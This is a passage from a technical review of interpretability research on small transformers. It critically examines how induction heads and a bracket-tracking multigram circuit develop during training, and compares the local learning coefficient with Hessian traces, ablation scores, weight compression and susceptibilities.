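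Two of Wang and colleagues' four runs formed only one induction head, so a second isn't necessary. Each run had as many previous-token heads as induction heads, but this is weak evidence that the heads develop in pairs. If two runs have one head of each type and two have two, the counts would match across all four runs by chance one time in six. The composition scores don't show separate pairs in the original run either, since both induction heads compose with the previous-token heads.

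The ablation check covers only the original run, so the delay between 1:7 and 1:6 has been observed only once. Repeating the check on run 4, which also has two induction heads, would show whether those heads form one after the other too.

### Hidden progress during a plateau

Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied sudden learning in transformers by measuring attention directly. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, they trained small transformers on arithmetic tasks in which the loss stays almost constant for a while and then drops sharply. In their main task, the model reads 16 numbers and must output the first, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair (modulo 17). The model has one layer with a single attention head and no softmax on its attention scores.

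The task has a known solution, so they could specify in advance which positions the head should attend to. If $A_{ij}$ is the attention from position i to position j, and Ω is the set of correct pairs of positions, their progress measure is

$$\mathrm{APM}=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}|A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)}|A_{ij}|}$$

This share rises from near 0 to about 0.8 over training, much more gradually than the loss falls. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss hardly changes but the share increases noticeably. During the plateau, the model has usually learned only the easy part of the task, copying the first number. It tends to repeat one token for the rest of its output, and the hidden vectors at different output positions are almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95.

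When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention at the correct positions by 10 from the first step of training, the model learned the task sooner, and the similarity between hidden vectors peaked at about 0.6. When they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2, the plateau lasted much longer. They also retrained the model with the embeddings and the query and key matrices fixed at their final values, and the plateau disappeared. Fixing the MLP layer alone or the embeddings alone did not remove it.

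These experiments support the claim that slow learning of the attention pattern prolongs the plateau, a causal claim that the evidence from the language model can't support. The language model's development looks similar in one respect, because previous-token matching rises in LM3, before the in-context learning score drops in LM4. But the arithmetic model learns one task with one head, whereas the language model's loss keeps falling throughout because it is learning many things at once. Gopalani and Hu also examined early checkpoints of the language models Pythia and OLMo-2, but only for repetition and similar hidden vectors, not for whether attention improves before the loss does.

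### Why in-context learning can appear and then fade

The language model still had its induction heads when training ended at step 50,000. In other settings, in-context learning appears and later disappears. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studied this in two-layer attention-only transformers. Each training sequence contains images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by another image that the model has to label.

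The model first solves the task with an ordinary induction circuit. A previous-token head in the first layer adds information about each image to the position of its label, and an induction head in the second layer matches the new image to an earlier one and copies that image's label. Later in training, the first-layer head attends to its own position instead of the previous token, so the label's position no longer contains information about the image. The second-layer head then has to match the new image to its label using an association stored in the weights, though it still copies the label from the context. The paper calls this hybrid strategy context-constrained in-weights learning.

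Singh and colleagues located the switch between the two strategies by moving weights between checkpoints. When they put first-layer weights from earlier in training into later checkpoints, those checkpoints behaved like the earlier model. Putting the final second-layer weights into the network left the emergence of in-context learning largely unchanged. The two strategies therefore share the second layer and differ mainly in the first.

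The shared layer also helps explain why a temporary strategy appears at all. In-context learning did not emerge quickly when the training data rewarded only that ability. It did emerge when Singh and colleagues fixed the second layer at weights from the middle of a run that had learned only the hybrid strategy. In their account, the induction circuit appears because it lowers the loss, lies close to the path towards the hybrid strategy, and forms faster. The two strategies cooperate by sharing the second layer and compete over the first, which Singh and colleagues call "coopetition".

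This fits the observation that the heads in the language model's circuit had other uses before they worked together. It also complements Carroll and colleagues' free energy explanation for regression transformers, in which the trade-off between loss and complexity may explain why the later solution replaces the earlier one. Singh and colleagues show which weights change when this happens.

Their account also suggests a test for the weight-refined LLC. If most of the change is in the first layer, the first-layer head's curve should move more during the switch than the second-layer head's. The result would be somewhat ambiguous, because a head's coefficient can also change when the heads around it change.

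### Does the LLC give a warning?

The published results don't show the LLC changing before the attention scores. The whole-model curve turns down at step 6,500, just as previous-token matching begins its main rise, and turns up at step 8,500, when LM4 begins. The GitHub curve for the two induction heads together peaks when the drop in the in-context learning score is already ending. Wang and colleagues claim only that the critical points coincide with the heads' development. Hoogland and colleagues plotted prefix matching separately for heads 1:6 and 1:7, so the attention scores might show the same delay between the heads. Wang and colleagues don't make that comparison.

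Turning points also make poor warnings because nobody can identify one until the curve has moved away from it. Smoothing the whole-model curve makes this worse, since it uses later checkpoints to locate earlier plateaus. An attention score can serve as a warning as soon as it passes a threshold. It also takes little compute, since it requires only one pass over a set of short sequences and no gradients.

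The composition score gives the earliest sign, several thousand steps before the induction heads form, but it is not yet clear that anyone could have used it as a warning. The model has 64 pairs of first- and second-layer heads, and Hoogland and colleagues chose which pairs to highlight after they knew which heads had become induction heads. K-composition between multigram heads fell during LM2, so the rise isn't common to all pairs. A fair test would fix a rule on one set of runs, apply it to new runs, and count both successes and false alarms.

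The LLC estimate could in principle change before an induction head forms, though not in the expected direction. Suppose u measures how well the previous-token head works, v measures how well the induction head works, and the loss is (1 − uv)², so both heads are necessary. The table shows what v would contribute to the estimate for the induction head at the settings for single heads (nβ = 30 and γ = 200), assuming perfect sampling.

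| State of the circuit | u | v | Slope of the loss in v | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither head works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Previous-token head half formed | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −4.0 |
| Both heads work | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |

Once the previous-token head begins to work, improving the induction head would lower the loss. The sampler moves toward weights with lower loss, so the estimate falls before the induction head has formed. The example's arbitrary units affect the size of this drop but not its direction.

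The fall in LM3 could be a dip of this kind, since it comes while the previous-token heads are forming and just before the induction heads form. If so, it would be a measurement error. It could still be useful as a warning, but not a reliable one, because induction heads also formed in the runs where Wang and colleagues found no LM3.

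## Finding a circuit that spans two layers

Researchers knew how induction heads work before anyone estimated their LLC. Wang and colleagues also report a circuit that nobody had described before, which they call the multigram circuit. In it, multigram heads in the first layer pass information to multigram heads in the second. The researchers noticed these heads because of their estimated LLCs, then tested for the circuit with ablations and composition scores.

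Wang and colleagues already had a reason to look around LM3. The two-layer model behaves much like a one-layer model until about then, so any cooperation between layers probably starts to matter at that point. Complex multigrams may require such cooperation. The researchers suspected that this cooperation might displace simpler multigrams that the heads had stored earlier.

### The readings diverge between layers

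They looked for displacement by estimating each head's LLC using data from a trained one-layer transformer. That model can predict simple multigrams but not patterns that need two layers, so the estimate should reflect how much information a head holds about simple multigrams.

Early in training, these readings resemble the same heads' readings on the Pile. They diverge around LM3, when the readings for the first-layer multigram heads begin to fall while those for the second-layer multigram heads are still rising. The second-layer readings don't begin to fall until LM5, and they fall much less.

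The previous-token, current-token and induction heads also show a large fall relative to the Pile. Wang and colleagues easily explain this, since these heads help with simple multigrams at step 8,500 and have other roles by the end of training. They did not expect the same fall in the first-layer multigram heads, because ablations show that those heads are mainly involved in multigrams throughout training. They hypothesized that the first-layer multigram heads stop handling some simple multigrams and start passing information to the second layer.

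The readings alone can't establish this, because readings against a reference model also fall when the two-layer model develops beyond that reference, even if no head has lost anything. This effect could be stronger in the first layer, where a change also disturbs the second-layer heads.

The paper's account of the discovery starts with the idea of displacement and presents the readings as a test of it. In his AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland instead starts with the readings, which he describes as the kind of signal that "can set you off". In both accounts, the evidence for a circuit comes from later tests.

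### Patterns that move to another head

The first test repeated the token analysis behind the head labels at two checkpoints, step 8,500 (the end of LM3) and step 50,000 (the end of training). At each one, Wang and colleagues ablated a head and looked at the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. Some patterns had moved:

| Pattern | Head at step 8,500 | Head at step 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Time spans, such as "one year ago" | 0:0 | 1:0 |
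| "more ... th", then "an" | 0:7 | 1:1 |
| Parts of words, as in "transient" and "transactions" | 0:7 | No longer 0:7; no successor named |

The "ago" example is the clearest. Head 1:0 showed no sign of handling these time spans at step 8,500, but by the end of training it handled them instead of head 0:0. Head 0:0 still handled "ago" only as the end of a word, as in "Santiago".

Head 0:7 changed more broadly. At step 8,500, n-grams made up 70 per cent of the tokens it most affected and repeated sequences another 23 per cent, leaving about 7 per cent for everything else, including brackets. By the end of training, n-grams made up 10 per cent and brackets 23 per cent. Another 61 per cent fitted no category, but on inspection many of these involved quotation marks or similar delimiters. The head now affected much the same tokens as 1:5, the second-layer head that specialises in closing brackets.

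These percentages are rough. At step 8,500, before the induction heads have formed, the program already assigns 18 to 38 per cent of each first-layer head's tokens to induction. It is presumably counting common phrases that happen to occur twice in the same context.

A list of the 1,000 most affected tokens also can't show that a head has lost a role. If 0:7 became very important for brackets, bracket tokens would push "transient" off its list even if the head still helped predict that word as much as before. Later layers can also partly compensate for an ablation, an effect called self-repair. Baker and colleagues cite several studies that found it in language models. Head 0:0 might therefore still help predict "ago" at the end of training, with 1:0 compensating when researchers remove it. The lists are better evidence that 1:0 gained a role than that 0:0 lost one. Measuring the loss on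 a fixed set of "ago" tokens at many checkpoints, with each head ablated in turn, would settle the question and show when the change happened.

In larger models, roles also move between heads. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. It reports that different heads can implement the same component at different times while the overall algorithm stays the same. A pattern moving from one head to another is therefore not in itself a sign that two layers have begun to work together.

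### Composition between multigram heads

If second-layer heads use the output of first-layer heads, the connection should be visible in their weights. Wang and colleagues calculated the K-composition score for each pair of first-layer and second-layer heads. This score measures how strongly the later head's keys can depend on the earlier head's output.

For all five first-layer multigram heads, composition scores with the second-layer multigram heads fall during LM2 and start to rise in LM4. Each first-layer head's scores with the six second-layer heads rise and fall closely together. Over the same period, composition between the first-layer multigram heads and the induction heads begins to decline, so connections between the layers are not strengthening in general.

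The scores are low. In the plots for first-layer multigram heads, they lie mostly between about 0.02 and 0.08, while two heads with unrelated weights would score about 0.06. Their level alone would not distinguish these pairs from random ones, so the evidence is that the scores change direction together. Thirty pairs doing this is weaker evidence than thirty independent results, because six scores rise at once if a first-layer head starts writing in a direction that all the second-layer keys can read.

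### Cutting a single path

Composition scores show that a connection is possible but not that the model uses it. To test that, Wang and colleagues used path patching, which changes what one component receives from another and leaves the rest of the computation intact. They applied it to head 1:5 on synthetic sentences containing brackets:

1. Run the model normally and record its loss on the closing mark.
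2. Run it again with the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads replaced by their averages, and save what head 1:5 writes.
3. Run it a third time with the first layer intact, but replace the output of 1:5 with the saved version.
4. Compare the loss with the loss from the first run.

In the third run, all second-layer heads except 1:5 receive their normal input. Any rise in loss must therefore come from the effect of the first-layer multigram heads on 1:5. Self-repair can't hide this effect, because no layer follows 1:5 to compensate.

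| Intervention | Quotation inside parentheses | Parentheses alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate 1:5 | Loss rises sharply | Loss rises sharply |
| Cut the path from first-layer multigram heads to 1:5 | Loss rises, starting around the predicted time | Loss rises during LM4, but only slightly by the end of training |

By the end of training, head 1:5 can close a simple parenthesis largely without the first-layer multigram heads, but it depends on them when a quotation is also open. This contrast is the best evidence for the circuit, because if replacing five heads' outputs had disrupted 1:5 just by giving it an unusual input, it should have done worse on both kinds of sentence.

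A plausible mechanism resembles the induction circuit. Second-layer bracket heads attend mainly to the opening mark that they need to close, while 0:7 spreads its attention more widely. A first-layer head could therefore record, at the opening quotation mark, that a parenthesis is already open. When 1:5 later attends to the quotation mark, it would receive information about both. Wang and colleagues haven't shown that the heads transmit this information. They also replaced all five first-layer multigram heads together, so the result doesn't show whether 0:7 is the head that matters. Patching the five separately would show this. Patching the two previous-token heads in the same way would provide a useful control, since the nested prediction may simply be more fragile than the simple one.

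### How much nesting the test covers

Nested brackets are difficult because the most recent opening bracket may already have been closed. *An induction head in disguise* reports that a head in another model fails for this reason. The head follows the latest opening bracket without tracking depth, so in the string "A (B (C) D" it attends more to the inner bracket, which is closed, than to the outer one, which is still open.

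The nested sentences in the path-patching experiment may not fully avoid this difficulty. The plotted loss is for a closing quotation mark together with a closing parenthesis, at a point where both marks are still open. A model could predict this pair by memorising one long skip n-gram: an opening parenthesis, then an opening quotation mark, then the closing pair. That would still be a complex multigram, and storing it might well take two layers, but it would not be a general procedure for nesting. Sentences with an inner pair that has already closed, or with three levels of brackets, would be a harder test, as would real sentences from the Pile, where the words around a bracket often indicate where it closes.

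As far as Wang and colleagues know, theirs is the first circuit for recognising a nested Dyck language to be found in a transformer trained on natural language. They consider this interesting because matched brackets underlie the formal grammars that describe recursive structure. Researchers had previously constructed transformers that recognise such languages, but Wang and colleagues did not compare their attention heads with those constructions.

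At least one earlier search in a language model had failed. In *Who cares about brackets?*, Clark, Roman and Thurnherr looked in GPT-2 small for a circuit that detects whether a position is inside brackets. They could not precisely identify one, and their evidence suggested that the information is spread widely across the network. This makes the claim to be first more believable, but it also suggests that larger models may not contain a similar circuit. The experiment tests only one combination of marks, so the word "recognising" overstates the result.

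### What remains unexplained

The current-token head 0:5 doesn't fit neatly into this account, and Wang and colleagues say they do not yet fully understand its role. Its composition with the second-layer multigram heads rises sharply towards the end of LM4 and drops just as sharply early in LM5. Because it attends almost entirely to the current token, it can do little more than add a transformed copy of that token to the residual stream. Second-layer heads might use this as a richer description of each token, at least for a while. Baker and colleagues list 0:5 as part of the induction circuit, a grouping they credit to Wang and colleagues. In their own analysis, the second-largest pattern of variation in the susceptibilities also separates 0:5, the previous-token heads and the induction heads from the multigram heads. Head 0:5 could serve both circuits, and the path-patching experiment can't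 rule that out because it leaves the head intact.

The causal evidence is also limited, because the "multigram circuit" includes eleven heads and the patching results cover only one receiving head and one kind of text. Patching the path into head 1:0 and measuring the loss on "ago", for example, would show whether that head also depends on the first layer or has memorised the phrase.

No one has fully replicated this finding so far. In Wang and colleagues' three additional runs, the multigram heads' readings on the Pile again fall after LM2, which is consistent with displacement but doesn't test for cooperation between layers. The composition and patching results come from the original run. Baker and colleagues' analysis of susceptibilities in the same trained model offers partial support. The third-largest pattern of variation involves closing delimiters in both layers, and the heads that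 load positively on it include 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5. But it explains only 0.73 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 0.11 per cent in the second, and they describe the match as less clear than for induction. They also analysed each layer separately, so the result shows that heads in both layers respond to delimiters, but not that one depends on another.

A replication would have to search for the roles again in each new run. *SMolLM* (2026) gives an example of the problem, using small models that write molecules as strings containing brackets. In the larger of two models, ablating one head on the first of eight passes raised bracket errors by 23 percentage points and left other kinds of error unchanged. In the smaller model, the effect was weaker and came from different heads in different training runs. A second language model could therefore have a multigram circuit without any single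 head like 1:5.

### Does displacement explain the fall in LM3?

The multigram circuit may explain why the whole-model LLC drops by 1.57 between steps 6,500 and 8,500. If first-layer heads discard simple multigrams before second-layer heads have stored as much information in their place, the network should temporarily hold less information. The LLCs measured against the one-layer model begin to diverge at about the time of the drop, as this explanation would predict.

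The other evidence involves changes that happen too late to explain the fall. At step 8,500, when the fall is over, head 0:0 still predicts "years ago" and head 0:7 still predicts "transient". These patterns moved in LM4 or LM5, while the whole-model LLC was rising. Composition between the multigram heads also starts rising only in LM4. Wang and colleagues say in their summary that the first-layer heads start to forget simple multigrams around the end of LM3. The fall began 2,000 steps before that, so forgetting would be a poor explanation for it.

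Moving a pattern from one head to another needn't lower the whole-model LLC, because the second head now has to store it. In some of the additional runs, the multigram heads' readings fall but the whole-model LLC does not. The one-layer model's LLC also falls for a while early in training, although the model has no second layer to take anything over. Displacement may contribute to the fall in LLC during LM3, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a fall. Estimating one joint LLC for all eleven multigram heads across LM3 would show whether they lose information as a group or only redistribute it.

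## Checking the curves against other measures

The evidence for the multigram circuit came from ablations and composition scores, while the LLC only helped identify which heads to test. Estimating an LLC for every head takes a lot of compute, which is hard to justify if a simpler measure would have led to the same heads. Wang and colleagues compared the LLC with several alternatives on the same training run.

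### Curvature at a single point

The Hessian trace is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight, so it measures total curvature at a checkpoint. The full Hessian of the two-layer model has about 11 trillion entries, too many to compute. Hutchinson's estimator avoids this by taking a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1 and calculating

$$v^{\top}Hv=\sum_i H_{ii}v_i^2+\sum_{i\neq j}H_{ij}v_iv_j$$

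Every $v_i^2$ is 1, so the first sum equals the trace. The terms in the second sum are as likely to be positive as negative, so their average over many random vectors approaches zero. Software that calculates gradients can also calculate the product Hv without storing H. Wang and colleagues used 100 text samples and 50 random vectors per checkpoint. For a single head, they treated the loss as a function of that head's weights alone.

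Estimating the trace reportedly takes about as much compute as estimating the LLC, but it is easier to set up. Its only settings are the number of samples and the number of vectors, and lowering either mainly makes the result noisier.

For the whole model, the trace shows the boundaries between LM1 and LM2 and between LM3 and LM4, but not the one between LM2 and LM3, where the LLC begins its small fall. The trace therefore does not support the least secure part of the LLC curve. After LM4, the LLC mostly levels off but the trace keeps rising.

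The quadratic valley may explain why the two measures can agree at first and then diverge. At the settings for single heads, a direction with a curvature h well below 6.7 adds about 0.075h to the LLC estimate. If every direction were this shallow, the estimate would be about 0.075 times the trace. In steeper directions the estimate levels off, at least with perfect sampling. If the curvature in one direction doubles from 50 to 100, the trace grows by 50, but the direction's contribution to the estimate grows only from 0.44 to 0.47. The trace may therefore keep rising after LM4 because steep directions are becoming steeper.

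Wang and colleagues argue that the Hessian trace and the LLC estimate are unlikely to share errors, since the trace uses second derivatives at a single point and the LLC estimate uses gradients at many nearby points. Agreement between them is therefore a good test of the sampler, but weaker evidence that the LLC estimate measures complexity, because the two methods measure nearly the same thing at low curvature. Plotting 0.075 times each head's trace next to its LLC would show how much the LLC adds.

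For single heads, the two measures rise and fall together in LM1, LM2 and LM5, but less reliably in LM3 and LM4, when the induction circuit forms. The traces are also so noisy that turning points are hard to identify. Head 1:6, for example, has a second peak that could be a real change, the end of a plateau or an artefact.

On GitHub code, the traces are even noisier. They don't reflect most stage boundaries and add no information beyond the traces on the Pile. Wang and colleagues consider this result inconclusive because some earlier runs that used less computation were oddly less noisy. For now, no measure of curvature confirms or contradicts the finding that 1:6 specialises in code.

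### The Fisher trace and the Hessian rank

The trace of the Fisher information matrix is an average over sequences x that the model itself generates:

$$\mathrm{tr}\,I(w)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_w}\sum_j\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w_j}\log p_w(x)\right)^2$$

The trace of the Fisher matrix is a sum of squares, so negative curvature can't reduce it, which helps at checkpoints that are not minima. If the training text had come from the model, the Fisher matrix would equal the Hessian of the population loss. To estimate the trace, Wang and colleagues generated text from each checkpoint and applied Hutchinson's estimator to it, with 30 sequences and five random vectors.

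They did this only for the whole model. The curve has much the same shape as the Hessian trace but is noisier, so they did not pursue it. Some of the noise comes from generating new text at every checkpoint, and some presumably from using a tenth as many random vectors. They suggest reusing the same text throughout training and adjusting how much each sequence counts.

The Hessian rank is more closely related to the theory, because half of it is a lower bound on the LLC. The rank, r, is the number of independent directions with nonzero curvature. Near a minimum, one can change coordinates so that the loss is the sum of a quadratic part in r variables and a remainder in the other variables. The quadratic part contributes r/2 to the LLC, and the remainder can only add to that.

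Researchers have to choose a threshold below which a curvature counts as zero. The eigenvalues of the Hessian H (the loss's curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions) often show no clear gap between large and small values, so the threshold is arbitrary. Wang and colleagues used a polynomial p that is close to 1 above the threshold and close to 0 below it, so the trace of p(H) is roughly the number of eigenvalues above the threshold. With a polynomial of degree 100, each random vector requires about 100 Hessian–vector products instead of one. Wang and colleagues used only one random vector and three text samples.

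They tried two thresholds. The first stayed at 500 throughout training and gave a curve somewhat like the trace's, but with little change early on. A threshold this high excludes many directions that contribute to the LLC estimates. The second was 7 per cent of the largest eigenvalue at each checkpoint and gave an uninterpretable curve. If the largest eigenvalue grows from 1,000 to 5,000, this threshold rises from 70 to 350, so a direction whose curvature stays at 200 drops out of the count.

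Wang and colleagues call these results inconclusive. They suggest testing the method on a toy model whose eigenvalues can all be computed, or choosing the threshold by how much the loss may rise after dropping the directions with eigenvalues below it. The second option would link the rank to a loss tolerance, as in the definition of the LLC.

Curvature tracked the LLC less closely in the regression model, where the two moved in opposite directions for long stretches. Hoogland and colleagues point out that the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue don't reflect degenerate directions, and that its rank is the same whether the loss in a direction is flat or rises like w⁴.

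The sampler's settings may also have contributed. With γ = 13.3 and nβ = 66.7, a direction contributes half its full amount at a curvature of 0.2, compared with 6.7 for the language model, so the estimate stops behaving like a trace at a much lower curvature. The comparison is rough because the two models have different loss functions. If this explanation is right, lowering γ/nβ for the language model should make its heads' LLC curves less like their traces.

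### Ablation scores over training

A head's ablation score is the rise in loss from ablating it. Computing the score requires no gradients, and sixteen heads at 100 checkpoints need only 1,600 evaluations of the ablated model. Wang and colleagues compared three replacements for a head's output: zeros, its average output, and its output on another sequence (resampling). These can give different scores. If a head produced the same useful vector for every text, replacing it with zeros would raise the loss, but the other two replacements would change nothing. In practice, the three curves mostly have the same shape. The main exception is head 1:3, whose score peaks at the end of LM2 only when zeros replace its output.

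| Head | LLC | Hessian trace | Ablation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:1, 0:4 (previous-token) | Form their own cluster | Plateau until their composition with the induction heads peaks | Rise in LM4 |
| 0:5 (current-token) | Forms its own cluster | Differs from the others in size | Rise from late LM2, peak in LM4, then fall |
| 0:0 (multigram) | Similar to the other multigram heads, but higher | Peaks with the other multigram heads | Much higher than the others until LM5 |
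| 1:6 (induction) | Clusters with 1:7 | Could pass for a multigram head | Less distinct than 1:7 |
| 1:7 (induction) | Clusters with 1:6 | Peaks later than the others | Rise clearly in LM4 |

Ablation shows the unusual early history of 0:0 better. The LLC makes 1:6 and 0:5 easier to distinguish, and it is the only one of the three measures that clearly groups the two induction heads.

At the end of training, resampling ablation ranks the heads in very nearly the same order as the LLC, and the Hessian trace ranks them similarly. Wang and colleagues call the match intriguing but report no rank correlation. Anyone who only wants to rank the heads of a finished model can therefore use resampling ablation and get nearly the same answer with a small fraction of the compute. The match also leaves open whether a high final LLC reflects what a head has memorised or only how much the model depends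 on the head.

The LLC could still be more informative about a head's history, but this is uncertain because Wang and colleagues ran their clustering algorithms only on the LLC curves and judged the ablation and trace curves by eye. Running the same algorithms on ablation curves for the Pile and GitHub would be a fair comparison.

Another argument for the LLC is that it has an exact definition and appears in the free energy formula. Ablation has no comparable theory, and researchers must choose among several replacements for what they remove. At the coarse scale used for language models, however, LLC estimates are only loosely tied to the theory, and they depend on γ and nβ much as an ablation score depends on the replacement.

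Estimating the LLC involves changing a head's weights, whereas ablation changes its output. Suppose that removing either of two heads raises the loss by 0.3 nats, but only one head's weights can change a lot without raising the loss much. The heads' LLCs should then differ even though their ablation scores are equal. The two measures' final rankings are similar, which suggests either that such cases are uncommon in this model or that the LLC estimates don't reveal them at the sampler settings used.

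### Compressing the weights

If the LLC measures how much information the weights contain, a network with a higher LLC should be harder to compress. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* develops this idea using the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data.

Suppose a sender wants to transmit n data points to a receiver who has the same network architecture but not the weights. The sender first describes the weights to limited precision, then encodes the data using the network's predictions. More precise weights take more bits but make the data shorter to encode. The best compromise is to specify the weights until the excess loss is about 1/n. The number of bits needed to single out a region of weights is minus the logarithm of its share of the total volume, so by the volume law the message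 exceeds the shortest possible encoding of the data by

$$R_n=\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O(1)$$

Here λ is the learning coefficient and m is the multiplicity. For a regular model, the main term is (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion. The paper proves that a code of this length exists if the data points are independent and some setting of the weights reproduces their distribution exactly. It does not prove that any practical compression method achieves that length.

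For practical compression, the paper has a less formal argument about quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of $n_q$ evenly spaced values. If the grid cells may be as large in volume as the low-loss region, the number of bits per weight is about

$$b=\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

where ε is the permitted rise in loss. A cell with the right volume may still not fit, because the low-loss region can be long and thin. The formula also gives unrealistic values for estimated LLCs. The experiments allowed a rise of 0.5 nats, for which the logarithm is 1, and the estimates were in the hundreds. For a model with 14 million parameters and an estimate of 300, the formula gives 0.00002 bits per weight. Only the predicted trend is testable.

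The experiments used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. At each checkpoint, the researchers found the smallest $n_q$ that kept the rise in loss within 0.5 nats. This number rose with the LLC, and linear fits accounted for at least 98 per cent of the variation.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lines cover selected ranges of checkpoints and both quantities mostly increase during training. Any two quantities that rise steadily over the same run will be strongly correlated. The paper also plots $n_q$ against the training step, and those curves look much the same. The paper is also inconsistent about which quantities are linearly related. Its formula predicts a linear relationship between the LLC and the number of bits, which is the logarithm of $n_q$, but its results section describes one between the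 LLC and $n_q$ itself.

The results for other ways of compressing or disturbing the weights are mixed:

| Method | What happens as the LLC rises |
|---|---|
| Replace weight matrices with products of smaller ones | The network usually has to keep more parameters, but this levels off late in training for the largest model |
| Add noise in proportion to each weight | The network mostly tolerates less noise |
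| Add equally strong noise to every weight | There is no simple relationship |
| Remove random heads and retrain | The curves are too irregular to compare |

Equally strong noise gave an unclear result, even though it might seem the closest of these to what the LLC sampler does. The paper suggests that changes in the size of the weights during training may explain this. The sampler also used preconditioning, so its noise was not equally strong for every weight.

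These comparisons all use whole networks. Comparing the sixteen heads of the two-layer model at a single checkpoint would be a better test, because it would remove the effect of training time. Researchers could quantise one head at a time and leave the other weights unchanged. They would need to set the tolerated rise in loss far below 0.5 nats, since removing a head raises the loss by no more than about that much. If the heads' compressibility ranking matched their LLC ranking better than their ablation ranking, the LLC would be measuring more than how much the model depends on each head.

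### Estimating the coefficient from the variance

The standard estimate depends on the checkpoint's own loss, which is a questionable reference point if the checkpoint isn't a minimum. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, avoids this dependence by using the variance of the sampled losses, a method Toru Imai proposed in 2019. Under the ideal volume law, this variance is λ/(nβ)², so multiplying it by (nβ)² gives λ. Random batches add further variance, so Cai evaluates the same weights on several batches and subtracts the variation between batches.

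The test used five small networks that classify handwritten digits. The averages for three epochs (passes through the training data) were:

| Estimate | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss minus the checkpoint's loss (standard) | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Average loss minus the lowest loss in the chain | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Variance without correction | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
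| Variance with correction | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

For the same checkpoints, the standard estimate rises throughout, two of the others fall, and the corrected variance falls and then rises. The shape of an LLC curve can therefore depend on the estimator. The differences may be smaller in other networks, since the large negative value at epoch 1 shows that these checkpoints started far from a minimum.

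The variance estimate could help explain why the standard estimate falls in LM3, between steps 6,500 and 8,500. A slope in the loss lowers the standard estimate and raises the variance estimate by the same amount, so the two would move in opposite directions if training had only entered a steeper stretch. Both should fall if the network had become more degenerate.

### Four checks before interpreting a curve

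1. Train the model again from other starting weights, and match heads by what they do. If a feature appears in only some runs, as the whole-model fall in LM3 does, its explanation also has to fit the runs without it.
2. Change γ, nβ and the step size one at a time, at several checkpoints on either side of the feature. If the feature moves, its timing is unreliable, and if it changes direction, it may come from the sampler. The size of the gradient or the corrected variance can help rule out a slope.
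3. Plot the ablation score for the same head on the same data. If the two curves have the same shape, a change in how much the model depends on the head may explain both, without any change in complexity.
4. Compare the curve with a second geometric measure. The Hessian trace is useful for checking the sampler, while quantising the head's weights more directly tests whether the LLC reflects the precision they need.

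## Testing for cause and moving to other models

Ablation scores and Hessian traces can show whether an LLC curve is sound, but they come from the same finished training run as the curve. Researchers found the turning points first and then looked for matching changes in the heads. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the evidence for the LLC "largely retrospective" and add that no study has yet demonstrated that a transition can be predicted before it occurs.

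To show that one change causes another, researchers have to intervene during training. Barez and colleagues describe an example from masked language models, which fill in missing words. These models learn to attend to grammatically related words before they improve on a grammar test, and suppressing that attention delays the improvement. An equivalent experiment with the LLC is harder because a head's LLC depends on both the weights and the data, so researchers can't set it directly. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) therefore change the training data in ways that, according to the theory, should alter the network's internal structure.

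### How a head responds to a single token

They choose the changes with susceptibilities, which Baker and colleagues use to measure how a head responds to a small shift in the data. If a share h of the text comes from a new source, the local posterior gains a factor of exp(−nβhΔL), where ΔL is the difference in loss between the two texts. This is why the response to a change in h is a covariance. For a shift towards a single token y after a context x, the susceptibility of head C is

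$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy}-L\big]$$

Here $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that one token, and $\phi_C$ is the rise in the ordinary loss when only the head's weights vary. The average of $\phi_C$, multiplied by nβ, is the weight-refined LLC estimate, so the susceptibility can be described as a kind of rate of change of the LLC.

The description is loose, because $\phi_C$ still measures the loss on the original text after the posterior has shifted. For example, suppose a network has one weight v, and its loss is av²/2 on the original text and bv²/2 on the new text. The LLC is 1/2 on every mixture of the two, so its rate of change is zero. Without a distance penalty, the susceptibility is (a − b)/(2a(nβ)²), which is zero only if a equals b. A nonzero susceptibility can therefore mean that the new text constrains the weight more tightly or less tightly than the original does,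 with no change in theoretical complexity.

Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average over all tokens before they interpret the sign. A negative value then means that weight changes that make the token less likely also tend to raise the overall loss, so the head probably helps to predict the token, which they call expression. A positive value suggests that the head hinders prediction of the token, which they call suppression. Both terms are relative to the head's average. Wang and Murfet found that, before this subtraction, the susceptibilities for induction patterns were all positive in the two-layer model, and induction heads differed from the other heads only in the size of the response.

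Susceptibilities seem to contain information that ablation does not. Baker and colleagues found only very small correlations between a token's susceptibility and either its loss or the change in its loss after ablation. By contrast, ranking the heads by their final LLC estimates gave almost the same order as one kind of ablation. The small correlations show that susceptibility and ablation measure different things, but not that the difference concerns complexity.

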